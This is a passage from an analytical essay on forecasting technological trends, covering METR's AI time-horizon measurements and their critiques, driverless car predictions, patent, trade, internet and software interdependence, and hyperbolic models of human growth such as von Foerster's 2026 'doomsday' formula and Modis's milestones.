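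That model gave nearly the same forecasts as METR's exponential until July 2026, so it was also too low by the spring. Its dates and numbers have been inaccurate, but the idea behind it could still be right. A third source of improvement, such as AI's help with AI research, might have arrived in time to keep growth going, and Ge and colleagues had said that a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning would do that. This makes the idea hard to test, since any continued growth can be attributed to a new breakthrough. To test it, a forecaster would have to say beforehand what the next source of improvement will be, or at least when growth will stop without one.

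Moss (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* by fitting several trends, including straight-line, accelerating and saturating ones. The forecasts depended heavily on the choice of trend, and the data gave little basis for choosing one. More recent data have ruled out some low ceilings, but can't rule out a ceiling of a month or a year.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

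A doubling of the time horizon represents the same gain in ability at every length only if tasks get harder by the same amount each time the human completion time doubles. METR's formula includes this assumption, since each doubling of human time lowers a system's log-odds of success by the same amount.

Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the 228 tasks. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a curve whose steepness could vary, and fitted it to the data. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

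To check that the flexible curve wasn't just fitting noise, they divided the tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their curve did better than the standard one under all twelve combinations of scoring and weighting methods they tried. Most of the improvement was for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the old and new methods give nearly the same results.

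Leading systems crossed the flat stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and the first reasoning models in late 2024. A tenfold increase in horizons during that period would therefore reflect a smaller gain in ability than other tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend on METR's chart, and one of their findings unexpectedly supports it. They estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and the rescaled estimates almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. METR's straight-line assumption had in effect averaged over the flat stretch. The chart may therefore be a good record of ability, though labelling its vertical axis in human time may be slightly misleading.

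The label matters more for forecasts, because nobody knows how difficulty rises beyond the longest tasks, which take people about 30 hours. Cotra gives a reason to expect another range where difficulty barely rises with length. One person has to debug a small program, because each step depends on the one before, but a team can divide a month-long project into parts. If most year-long projects are really collections of shorter ones, a system that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to keep a project of any size going, with some copies managing and others doing the work. Its horizon would then rise sharply after a small gain in ability.

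Cotra doubts that dividing a long project into parts would fully work, since people benefit from understanding the whole project. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. But it would be risky to predict when AI will do a year's work by counting doublings from a 40-hour working week. A year of work is about 50 times as long, or between five and six doublings, and those doublings could be much easier or harder than the last six.

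### Clean tasks and real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a program that checks whether the answer is right. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that this makes them too unrealistic for us to learn much from them about the automation of jobs, and cites METR's own list of how they differ from real work. The tasks involve no other people or competing agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few carry the risk of a single mistake that can't be undone, such as a programmer deleting a customer's database.

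In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates that AI systems reach 80% success on real research tasks about nine minutes long at Google and sixteen minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure allows for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Projections from benchmark scores give task lengths 41 times the Google estimate and 33 times the OpenAI estimate.

Some of that gap comes from how METR measures task length. METR uses the time a task would take someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. A task that METR counts as ten hours could then take the researcher who assigns it one hour. If the full factor of ten applied, the remaining gap would be three- or fourfold. But Naam argues that the gap has been widening, since OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections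 did.

OpenAI's own figures show that its agents improved faster on longer tasks. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those of four to eight hours. The gap between the two groups in each month shows how much success falls when tasks get twice as long. On the logistic scale, the seven months of progress offset between one and a half and three such doublings. The length of task that agents could complete at a given success rate therefore doubled every two and a half to five months, about as fast as on METR's tasks.

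Both findings can be true, because success rose more on long tasks than on shorter ones, and an 80% horizon depends mainly on short tasks. People may also have learned which jobs to give to agents. On these figures, horizons are much shorter on real work than on the benchmark, but they are not clearly growing more slowly. If both double every 131 days, even a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, a delay of 22 months. If horizons on real work grow more slowly, the delay would keep growing.

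An average also hides large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded alone 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them, and 25% when writing the code that runs finished models.

METR largely accepts the objection. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the whole piece of work than when an automatic check did. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. But it also found similar exponential trends in other fields, at different levels. This supports forecasting the direction of progress, and perhaps its rate, better than forecasting when AI will reach a given level.

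The November tasks were partly an attempt to measure messier work. In one, METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier had been clearly below it. Systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on work like this to remain hard to establish, since people have to judge each result and may disagree.

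The Remote Labor Index avoids some of these problems by using real, paid freelance projects. People compare the AI system's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had each scored about 21%.

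This is strong evidence that progress extends beyond tasks a computer can grade automatically. It is weaker evidence about office work in general, because a freelance project comes with a brief and a definite end, while an employee often has to work out what needs doing. A client would also have to check everything, since the system matches the professional on only 41% of projects.

Two scores are too few to forecast the next one. If the index repeats its last gain over the coming year, it will reach about 80% at the end of 2027 if the gain is measured in percentage points, or about 95% if it is measured on the logistic scale. The last few points may also be the slowest if they include projects that need something AI systems still lack.

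### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have a longer record of forecasts, in which permission matters much more. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. In April 2017, Google's project, by then a separate company called Waymo, began offering rides to members of the public around Phoenix, Arizona, with an employee behind the wheel. Waymo opened rides with nobody in the driver's seat to the general public there in October 2020. Brin was therefore right if a ride with a safety driver counts, and three years too early if it doesn't.

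Forecasts of how soon self-driving cars would be widely used did much worse. In 2016 Ford planned to have cars without steering wheels or pedals in commercial service by 2021, and John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. Zimmer also expected private car ownership to almost disappear in major American cities by 2025. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. None of this happened on time, and Ford and Volkswagen shut down their joint self-driving company, Argo AI, in 2022.

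The available measurements could make such dates look reasonable. California required companies to report how often a safety driver had to take over from the software. Waymo's cars went about 1,200 miles between takeovers in its first report, which covered most of 2015, and about 5,100 miles in 2016. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, about a hundred times the 2016 distance. If the distance between takeovers had kept quadrupling each year, it would have reached 500,000 miles by about 2020.

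The average distance Waymo's test cars drove in California between takeovers by the human driver rose only to about 5,600 miles in 2017. At that rate of improvement, a hundredfold gain would take half a century. In 2018 the distance roughly doubled, to about 11,000 miles. A forecast of continued improvement would have been right throughout, but a single year's improvement was no use for predicting when a given level would be reached. The distance between takeovers was also a poor measure, because most takeovers would not have ended in a crash, and companies chose where to drive and had some discretion over which takeovers to report.

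Forecasters also underestimated how much the remaining errors would matter. An agent that fails at a programming task usually wastes some time and money, whereas a car that misreads one unusual junction can kill somebody. Rare situations therefore delayed the whole service even after the cars could handle ordinary driving. Regulators could also withdraw permission suddenly. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

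Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). Waymo calculates that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The analysis is the company's own and compares driving only where Waymo operates, so it doesn't measure how the cars would perform in other conditions, such as on a snowy mountain road.

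On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around the highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept running on city streets. Carscoops reported that by the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix.

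## Measured trends in interdependence

Machines that depend less on their users often depend more on other machines. Waymo's cars, for example, drive without a human driver but need detailed maps, mobile networks, specialised chips and remote staff to advise a car that gets stuck. Interdependence has no single measure comparable to the time horizon, so the evidence comes from patents and from networks of trade, communication and software.

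### Growth by combination

The economist Brian Arthur and Wolfgang Polak argued in 2006 that inventors always build new technologies from existing ones, and that each new technology can become a component of later ones. A laser, for example, needs highly reflective mirrors, a very pure material to amplify the light and a source of light at the right wavelength. If they are right, technology could become more interconnected without anyone intending it, because every invention gives later inventors more to combine. But combining things doesn't always create lasting dependence, since an axe still works if the hammer used to make it breaks.

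The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that is one step away from what already exists. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, turn this idea into a model of growth. In its simplest form, where nothing is ever lost, the model is

M_(t+1) = M_t + α(2^(M_t) − M_t − 1)

M_t is the number of objects at step t, and α is the share of possible combinations that produce a new object at each step. There are 2^M ways to choose any number of objects from M. Subtracting M and 1 removes the M choices with a single object and the one choice with none.

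If every combination works (α = 1), two objects become 3, then 7, then 127, then about 10^38. The formula recounts old combinations at every step, but Cortês and colleagues found that correcting for this slows the growth only slightly.

If only 1% of combinations work, the number of objects instead stays nearly flat for a long time and then rises suddenly. Two objects can be combined in one way, so a third takes about 100 steps to appear. Three objects can be combined in four ways, which cuts the wait to 25 steps. With four objects there are 11 combinations and the wait is about nine steps, and with five there are 26 and the wait is about four. Each new object at least doubles the number of combinations, because it can replace a member of any earlier combination.

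The model is very little help in predicting when the rise will come, because the timing depends heavily on α. In the calculations of Cortês and colleagues, which allow fractions of an object, growth explodes after 85 steps if α is 1%, but only after 7,800 steps if it is 0.01%. A forecaster would have to estimate α during the flat stretch before the rise, when there is almost no growth to measure.

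Growth is even harder to forecast in a variant of the model that lets people improve single objects as well as combine them. Growth in this variant is steady and exponential at first. With 1% growth per step and an α of one in a million, the exponential lasts for about 210 steps and then gives way to the explosion with essentially no warning. An analyst who fitted an exponential to the first 200 steps would get an excellent fit but would not predict the explosion.

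Objects can also disappear. In the example with two objects and an α of 1%, the collection shrinks to nothing if it loses more than 0.5% of its objects per step. This may parallel what happened in the isolated societies that lost technologies.

*Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work To Construct Their Expanding Phase Space?* (2022) argues that the model roughly fits the growth of human tools over about 2.5 million years, as well as the growing complexity of molecules and species. This is weak evidence, because α is adjustable and many formulas, including hyperbolic growth, are flat and then steep. The explosion also isn't inevitable. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) mentions related models in which ageing effects sometimes prevent it. Cortês and colleagues also suggest a version in which the number of inventors limits how many combinations can be tried,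 but leave it for future work.

### Two centuries of American patents

In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) used American patents from 1790 to 2010 to test the idea that inventions are combinations of technologies. Patent examiners label each invention with one or more of about 161,000 codes, each representing a technical capability. Youn and colleagues treated the codes as components and counted how often new codes and new combinations appeared.

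Patents, codes and combinations all grew exponentially until about 1870. After that, new codes became much rarer, while combinations kept pace with patents. Throughout the two centuries, about six in ten new patents used a combination that no earlier patent had used.

This supports Arthur's account of how people invent, but it doesn't show the explosion the model predicts. New combinations grew in proportion to patents, and patents grew roughly exponentially. Inventors weren't short of things to combine, since 161,000 codes make about 13 billion pairs and the United States had granted fewer than ten million patents. The limit was more likely the number of inventors, or the number of combinations anyone would want. Youn and colleagues give an espresso-making toothbrush as an example of a combination nobody would want.

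The slowdown in new codes may be partly an artefact. When the patent office creates a code, it also applies the code to any older patents that fit. A code created in 1980 can therefore count as a component from 1860 if one patent from that year fits it, which makes the nineteenth century look richer in new components than it seemed at the time.

The patents give mixed evidence about interdependence. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one code, compared with about 12% by the end of the period, so the typical invention now draws on more capabilities. But among patents with several codes, the share that mixed distant fields, with codes from more than one broad class, rose from about half before 1930 to about 70% after the Second World War, then began to fall around 1970 and has since returned to about half.

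### Trade

Records of trade go back much further than those of most networks. Economists usually measure trade's importance by trade openness, which is exports plus imports as a share of GDP, the value of everything an economy produces. World openness reached about 30% in 1912, fell substantially during the two world wars and passed 50% at the start of this century, according to Our World in Data (2024). In 2022 it was 63%, the highest on record.

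The rise before 1914 was less steady than those figures suggest. Naked Capitalism's *Trade Globalisation in the Last Two Centuries* measures openness by exports alone and reports that it doubled between 1827 and 1870, then stagnated until the First World War. Between the wars it fell below its early nineteenth-century level, and it did not return to its 1870s level until the late 1970s. An analyst in 1870 who expected openness to keep doubling every 43 years would have overestimated the figure for the late 1970s almost sixfold. Anyone who claims that evolution favours cooperation on ever larger scales has to allow for setbacks that last for decades.

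Growth in openness also stalled after the 2008 financial crisis. Openness fell sharply in 2009, though by much less than the 30% collapse of the Great Depression, and recovered the next year. But a World Economic Forum analysis (2016) found no sign that the earlier upward trend had returned. A chart of world exports from 1990 to 2024 in the World Bank's *Building Resilience in an Era of Structural Uncertainty* (2026) has two peaks marked at 31% of GDP, which looks more like a plateau than continued growth.

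Trade may now be growing faster than the economy again. *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics* (2026), from the World Trade Organization (WTO), estimates that trade volume rose by about 4.7% in 2025 and world GDP by 2.9%. In October 2025 the WTO predicted that goods trade would grow by only 0.5% in 2026, mainly because of American tariffs, according to Business Standard's *WTO downgrades global trade growth forecast to 0.5% for next year* (2025). A year later it expected 3.9%. Goods used for AI, such as chips, accounted for 47% of the growth in the value of trade in the first half of 2026, as The Business Times' *WTO lifts goods trade forecast on AI boom but cuts services outlook* (2026) reports. Judged against the later forecast, the first had the right direction but was too low by a factor of almost eight.

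Trade as a share of GDP is also a poor measure of how much countries depend on each other. China's trade fell from 64% of its GDP in 2006 to 37% in 2023, according to Our World in Data (2025), but this was because its economy grew even faster than its exports, not necessarily because its customers needed it any less. Ten traders handled about 85% of the world's exports of AI-related goods in 2025, so losing one of them could do far more damage than you would expect from its share of total trade.

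### Internet traffic and internet users

In the late 1990s, people in the telecoms industry often claimed that internet traffic was doubling every three months, or every 100 days. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T, checked the claim against the available data. His *Summary on Internet traffic growth myths* links the 100-day version to WorldCom and its subsidiary UUNet. The figures below, from Odlyzko (2002), in *Bytes and bits*, are for the main long-distance links in the United States.

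| December | Terabytes per month |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 1 |
| 1994 | 16.3 |
| 1996 | 1,500 |
| 1998 | 5,000 to 8,000 |
| 2001 | 40,000 to 70,000 |

The claim that Internet traffic doubled every 100 days was true only briefly. Traffic doubled about every three and a half to four months between the end of 1994 and the end of 1996, and about once a year before and after that. A forecaster who extrapolated a doubling every 100 days from the end of 1996 would have overestimated traffic at the end of 2001 by a factor of roughly 7,000 to 12,000.

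The more cautious forecast would also have been wrong. Traffic doubled every year from 1990 to 1994, and continuing that trend gives about 2,100 terabytes a month at the end of 2001. Actual traffic was 19 to 34 times that. The forecast would have had the long-run growth rate right, but because of two years of exceptional growth, it would have reached the actual 2001 level four or five years late.

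Simple arithmetic could have shown that the claim of internet traffic doubling every three months was exaggerated. As Odlyzko points out in *Internet growth*, that rate means a 16-fold rise each year, or almost 17-million-fold in six years. By the end of 2000, each of the world's users would have had to receive about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most had modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits per second and used them for less than an hour a day.

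The annual doubling was surprisingly regular. Traffic from the United States to the Swiss academic network grew by 88% a year for almost five years. When the network tripled the capacity of that congested link at the end of 1998, traffic grew faster than usual only briefly. Odlyzko attributes the regularity to a mixture of technology, economics and social habits, and thinks it has even less of a technical basis than Moore's law. The pattern is therefore useful for planning a network, but gives little reason to expect the same growth rate decades ahead.

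In 2000 the head of Level 3, a company that sold network capacity, cited the exaggerated claim to financial analysts as proof that the US fibre supply couldn't meet demand. Odlyzko thinks the claim helped inflate the bubble in optical networking shares.

Traffic is a poor measure of how much people depend on the internet, because a film uses far more capacity than a hospital's request for blood. The share of people online is a slightly better measure. It was 15% in 2005, passed 25% in 2009 and reached half in 2019 (ABC Color, *La tasa de personas conectadas a internet en el mundo supera por primera vez el 75 %*, 2026). In 2026 it is 76%, or 6.3 billion people, according to International Telecommunication Union (ITU) estimates (IT-Online, *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist*, 2026). The share is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones.

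The share of people online can't exceed 100%, so Fisher and Pry's method suits it. A straight line on their scale through 25% in 2009 and 50% in 2019 gives 68% in 2026 and doesn't reach 76% until about 2029. That forecast would have been about three years late, which is good by the standards of this field. Annual changes are harder to interpret because revisions to the estimates can be larger than the changes themselves. The ITU's *Global number of Internet users increases, but disparities deepen key digital divides* (2025) raised the estimate for 2024 by 300 million people, more than the 240 million who came online the following year.

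### How much a larger network is worth

Robert Metcalfe, who co-invented the Ethernet system for linking computers, proposed that a network's value grows with the square of its number of users. Ten users can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, so doubling the users roughly quadruples the possible connections.

Metcalfe's law began around 1980 as a slide that Metcalfe made to persuade customers to build networks large enough to be useful. *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networks* (Metcalfe, 2006) gives the cost of a network of n users as C·n and its value as A·n², where C is the cost per user and A is the value per connection. The value exceeds the cost once n is greater than C/A. The first Ethernet card Metcalfe's company sold cost $5,000 in 1980, and the price fell to $1,000 by 1982. If C were the price of a card and A were $50, the break-even size would have fallen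 from 100 users to 20.

*A refutation of Metcalfe's Law* (Odlyzko and Tilly, 2005) objects that connections are not equally valuable. Most people would pay more to keep in touch with family than with a random stranger. Suppose a user's most valuable contact is worth one unit, the next half a unit, the next a third, and so on. The total for each user then grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of users, n, and the value of the whole network as n·log n. Someone in a network of a million gets about twice as much from it as someone in a network of a thousand, compared with about a thousand times as much under Metcalfe's law.

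The two formulas also imply different behaviour by companies. The Kurzweil Library's *Researchers: Metcalfe's Law overshoots the mark* (2005) gives the example of two networks with 1,048,576 members each. Joining them adds 100% to their combined value under Metcalfe's law but 5% under n·log n. Odlyzko and Tilly argue that the smaller gain helps explain why network operators still disagree about connecting to each other.

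Metcalfe replied that nobody had fitted either formula to real networks, and that the law applied mostly to small networks approaching the size at which they pay for themselves. Zhang and Xu later tested the formulas in *Facebook and Tencent Data Fit a Cube Law Better than Metcalfe's Law*, using each company's revenue as the value of its network. Facebook's figures up to 2013 fitted the square of its number of users best, but by 2020 they fitted the cube better, with n·log n a much poorer fit.

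We probably can't learn much about networks from these fits. Facebook's revenue can rise because advertisers pay more for each user, even if users gain nothing from one another. Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, lost about 20 million monthly users between 2018 and 2019 while its revenue rose 19%. A formula in which value depends only on the number of users, and rises with it, would have predicted a fall in revenue.

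Under Metcalfe's law, the internet's value would increase by 73% when the remaining quarter of humanity comes online, compared with 33% if value grows in proportion to n·log n. Neither formula measures dependence, since losing a highly valued network may do little harm if another can replace it.

### Software

Dependence is unusually easy to count in software. Programmers usually import packages of ready-made code, which import other packages in turn. Kikas and colleagues found in *Structure and Evolution of Package Dependency Networks* (2017) that the number of direct and indirect dependencies in JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, had grown by 60% in one year. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated in *Small World with High Risks* (2019) that installing an average package from npm, the largest collection of JavaScript code, meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

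Some of those packages are tiny. In March 2016 a programmer withdrew left-pad, an eleven-line npm package that added spaces or other characters to the start of text. Thousands of projects could not be built until npm restored it a few hours later. Kikas and colleagues found that JavaScript and two other languages were becoming more vulnerable to the loss of their most popular package but less vulnerable to the loss of most others, a difference that the average number of dependencies would not have shown.

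The worst failures may involve only short chains of dependence. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers, and Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines but included computers at airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while its main American rivals recovered sooner.

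Counting links would have given little warning of this, because each customer had only one link to CrowdStrike. The damage came from so many important organisations depending on the same company. The outage shows how far a failure can spread, but we can't tell from one outage whether such failures are becoming larger. Finding out would require comparable records of outages over several decades, including those that companies did not want to publicise.

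### Which trends have reversed

Trade openness is the only one of these measures that has collapsed, and measured by exports alone, it took about a century to regain its earlier level. The combination of distant fields in American patents has also fallen back to its pre-1930 level. Internet use and the number of combinations in patents have kept rising.

The lack of a reversal in patents is little evidence that the trend will last, because Youn and colleagues count every combination ever used, and a running total can't fall. The share of people online could fall, but large numbers of people have used the internet for only about thirty years. Export openness did not collapse for more than forty years after 1870, and an analyst in 1913 could have mistaken that for evidence that it never would.

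## Accelerating growth in human history and the dates it pointed to

Estimates of the world's population go back much further than patent and trade records, which cover only about two centuries. Population is also a rough guide to technology, because for most of history societies could support many more people only by finding better ways to produce food.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, used such estimates to forecast that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. They collected 24 estimates for dates between the time of Christ and 1958, and fitted this formula:

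N = 1.79×10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. The growth is hyperbolic, so the percentage growth rate rises with the population. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

They explained the acceleration by cooperation. Fruit flies crowded into a milk bottle follow an S-curve, but people can communicate and work together, so von Foerster and colleagues treated humanity as a single player in a game against nature, and assumed that the player gets better as it gains members:

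growth rate = a₀·N^(1/k)

Here a₀ is a constant. They estimated from the data that k is 0.990 ± 0.009. If k is exactly 1, doubling the population doubles its percentage growth rate.

The exact day, 13 November, was a joke. UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020), an alumni profile, notes that it was von Foerster's birthday and calls the formula tongue-in-cheek. The forecast had a margin of error of five and a half years either way and applied only if the population kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Two weeks later, Science News left that condition out of its headline, *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960).

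The joke also had a serious purpose. Optimists thought that technology would always feed a growing population, and von Foerster and colleagues agreed because it had done so for a hundred generations. They concluded that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. To prevent this, they wanted a "peoplo-stat", some way of holding the average family to just over two children.

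| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1994 | 5.6 billion | 5.7 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion |

Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to doomsday, the population was still slightly larger than the formula predicted. But growth had fallen below the required rate long before. The formula required growth of 1.7% a year in 1970, when actual growth was about 2%, and 3% in 1994, when actual growth was about 1.5%. Because the population had moved above the predicted level in the 1960s, anyone who looked only at the total would have missed the shortfall in growth. Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, puts the start of the divergence in the early 1970s.

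The formula failed because birth rates fell. Women had about five children on average in the early 1960s and have between two and three now. Fewer children die young, girls spend longer at school, and contraception is easier to get, though some governments also put heavy pressure on parents to have fewer children. Families are now close to the size that von Foerster and colleagues wanted, although no worldwide peoplo-stat was set up. On 13 November 2026, the world had about 8.3 billion people.

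As a rough hindcast, von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, with the population figures available in his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These margins are measured against the date from the 1960 fit, not against anything that happened. They show that the estimate was stabilising, but it could still be wrong if the growth process changed. The formula also fails for the distant past, since it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

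### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer explained hyperbolic growth more clearly in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). First, a larger population contains more potential inventors, and inventing something, such as a better plough, takes the same effort however many people use it. So the growth rate of technology should be proportional to the number of people. Second, for most of history better technology increased population instead of income, because families grew until incomes fell back to subsistence. Population therefore rose with technology, and its growth rate was proportional to its size, which is von Foerster's equation with k equal to 1.

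Kremer's explanation can also account for the break in the trend after the 1960s. The second step stops working once people get rich enough to prefer smaller families, which Kremer allowed for in his model, but the first step can continue. In the simple version of the model, technology grows at a constant percentage rate if the population stays constant, so hyperbolic growth becomes exponential. AI systems that do research could restart the acceleration by increasing the number of inventors without population growth.

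As a check, Kremer compared regions that were separated at the end of the last ice age, when rising seas flooded the land bridges that joined Eurasia and Africa to the Americas, and Australia to Tasmania and the much smaller Flinders Island. If larger populations produce more ideas, the larger regions should have been further ahead when Europeans began to reconnect them around 1500. By then, Eurasia and Africa together had about five people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. Tasmania had simpler technology than Australia, and the people of Flinders Island had died out.

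Five regions would fall into the predicted order by luck only one time in 120. However, the regions differed in more than size. Eurasia had many of the plants and animals best suited to farming, and a few hundred people on a small island could die out after a couple of bad years, however inventive they were. The comparison supports Kremer's claim that larger populations advance further, but five regions can't show that the rate of progress is proportional to population.

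### Sudden jumps or steady acceleration

Robin Hanson, another economist, proposed a different pattern in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), in which each way of life has its own constant growth rate and the rate jumps when a new way of life takes over. Hanson fitted this pattern to two million years of estimated world output. In his fit, output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and about every 900 years under farming, and it would eventually double about every six years under industry.

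Each change of mode made growth between 140 and 250 times faster. A third change of the same size would make the economy double every nine to sixteen days. Earlier modes had multiplied output a few hundred times before the next one arrived, which Hanson took as a weak reason to expect a new mode within the next century. Two transitions are very little evidence, though. World output also grows by only about 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years. Hanson's model allows for this by treating the present economy as still a mixture of farming and industry, but growth has slowed since the 1960s instead of approaching the six-year doubling time.

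If growth is hyperbolic, forecasters can see it accelerating long before the end. But if Hanson is right, growth can look steady for centuries and then become a hundred times faster, and the earlier growth rate can't be used to predict when that will happen.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) kept the hyperbolic pattern but added random shocks. Their effects last, as in a random walk. A plague, for example, leaves a smaller economy, which then grows more slowly. The model therefore gives a range of dates for infinite output, with a median of 2047 when fitted to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. Roodman took this as a sign that growth is unstable, not as a literal prediction.

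Given the data up to about 1970, the model predicts considerably faster growth than occurred over the next half-century. The model includes random shocks, so a few bad years would be consistent with it, but a slowdown lasting five decades looks more like a change in the underlying process. Kremer's explanation suggests that the process changed when extra output stopped producing extra people.

Hyperbolic growth and Hanson's jumps are also hard to tell apart because the ancient data are poor. Estimates of world population collected by the US Census Bureau range from 170 to 400 million for AD 1 and from about 250 to 345 million for AD 1000. The population may therefore have doubled over that millennium or fallen by more than a third, so forecasters can't tell whether growth was speeding up. Von Foerster's formula gives 95 million for AD 1 and 187 million for AD 1000, both well below those ranges,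 so its close fit depended on the choice of estimates. Output figures are worse, because researchers multiply these population estimates by a guess at output per person.

### Milestones from the Big Bang to the internet

Another way to measure acceleration is to list the most important events in history and see how quickly they follow one another. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, combined thirteen such lists, with 302 dates in all. The lists included the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", others from the American Museum of Natural History and *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, one that the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer drew up on request, and one by Modis. Modis grouped the dates into 28 clusters and treated each cluster as one milestone. The milestones included the first multicellular life, the first stone tools, writing and the Industrial Revolution.

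To turn the dates into a measure of complexity, Modis defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all the milestones are equally important, then

added complexity = constant/gap

A milestone followed by a gap of 50 years adds twice as much complexity as one followed by a gap of 100. Nobody measured complexity separately, so the graph only shows the reciprocals of the gaps.

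Kurzweil reprinted Modis's milestones in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) as evidence of exponential progress. In Moscow, the physicist Alexander Panov had independently drawn up a list of 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. Panov relied mostly on Russian books and articles, and Korotayev found that the two lists had no sources in common. Modis lists ten milestones between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Panov lists seven, and few of them match.

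Korotayev, a historian who uses mathematical models, had serious doubts about how both men had chosen and dated their events. Then he fitted a curve to each list. For Modis's milestones, in the version that Kurzweil used, the best fit was

rate = 2.054/x^1.003

The rate is the number of milestones per year, and x is the number of years left until a singular date, which came out as 2029. The formula accounted for 99.89% of the variation (R² = 0.9989). Panov's list gave almost the same formula, with a date of 2027. Since the exponent is close to 1, the rate is roughly 2/x. There was about one milestone per thousand years 2,000 years before the singular date, and about one per century 200 years before it. Korotayev was astonished by the match, and points out that Kurzweil had called the pattern exponential without noticing that it was hyperbolic.

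### How much the fit proves

A rate of 2/x means that the next milestone arrives after x/2 years, so each milestone halves the time left. Any list in which each event is about half as old as the one before will produce nearly the same formula. Modis's method makes such a list likely. To find clusters of dates, Modis sorted the dates into time buckets that get longer further back in time, choosing the buckets so that each would contain one cluster. If the buckets grow in proportion to their age, having one milestone in each is enough to give a rate close to a constant divided by x.

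The high R² is less impressive than it looks because the gaps between milestones shrink from six billion years to 45 years. Over that range, a formula can be wrong by about 20% at a typical point and still have an R² of 0.9989. For example, the formula gives a gap of 108 million years between the first mammals and the first flowering plants, while Modis's dates are 71 million years apart.

Almost all of the information about the singular date comes from the last few milestones. Moving the date by a century changes x for the first stone tools by less than 0.005%. We can see how uncertain the date is by using the simplified formula, 2.054/x, to calculate it from one gap at a time:

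| Gap in Modis's list | Length | Singular date it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Renaissance to Industrial Revolution | 314 years | 2106 |
| Industrial Revolution to modern physics | 125 years | 2032 |
| Modern physics to nuclear energy and DNA | 50 years | 2003 |
| Nuclear energy and DNA to the internet | 45 years | 2042 |

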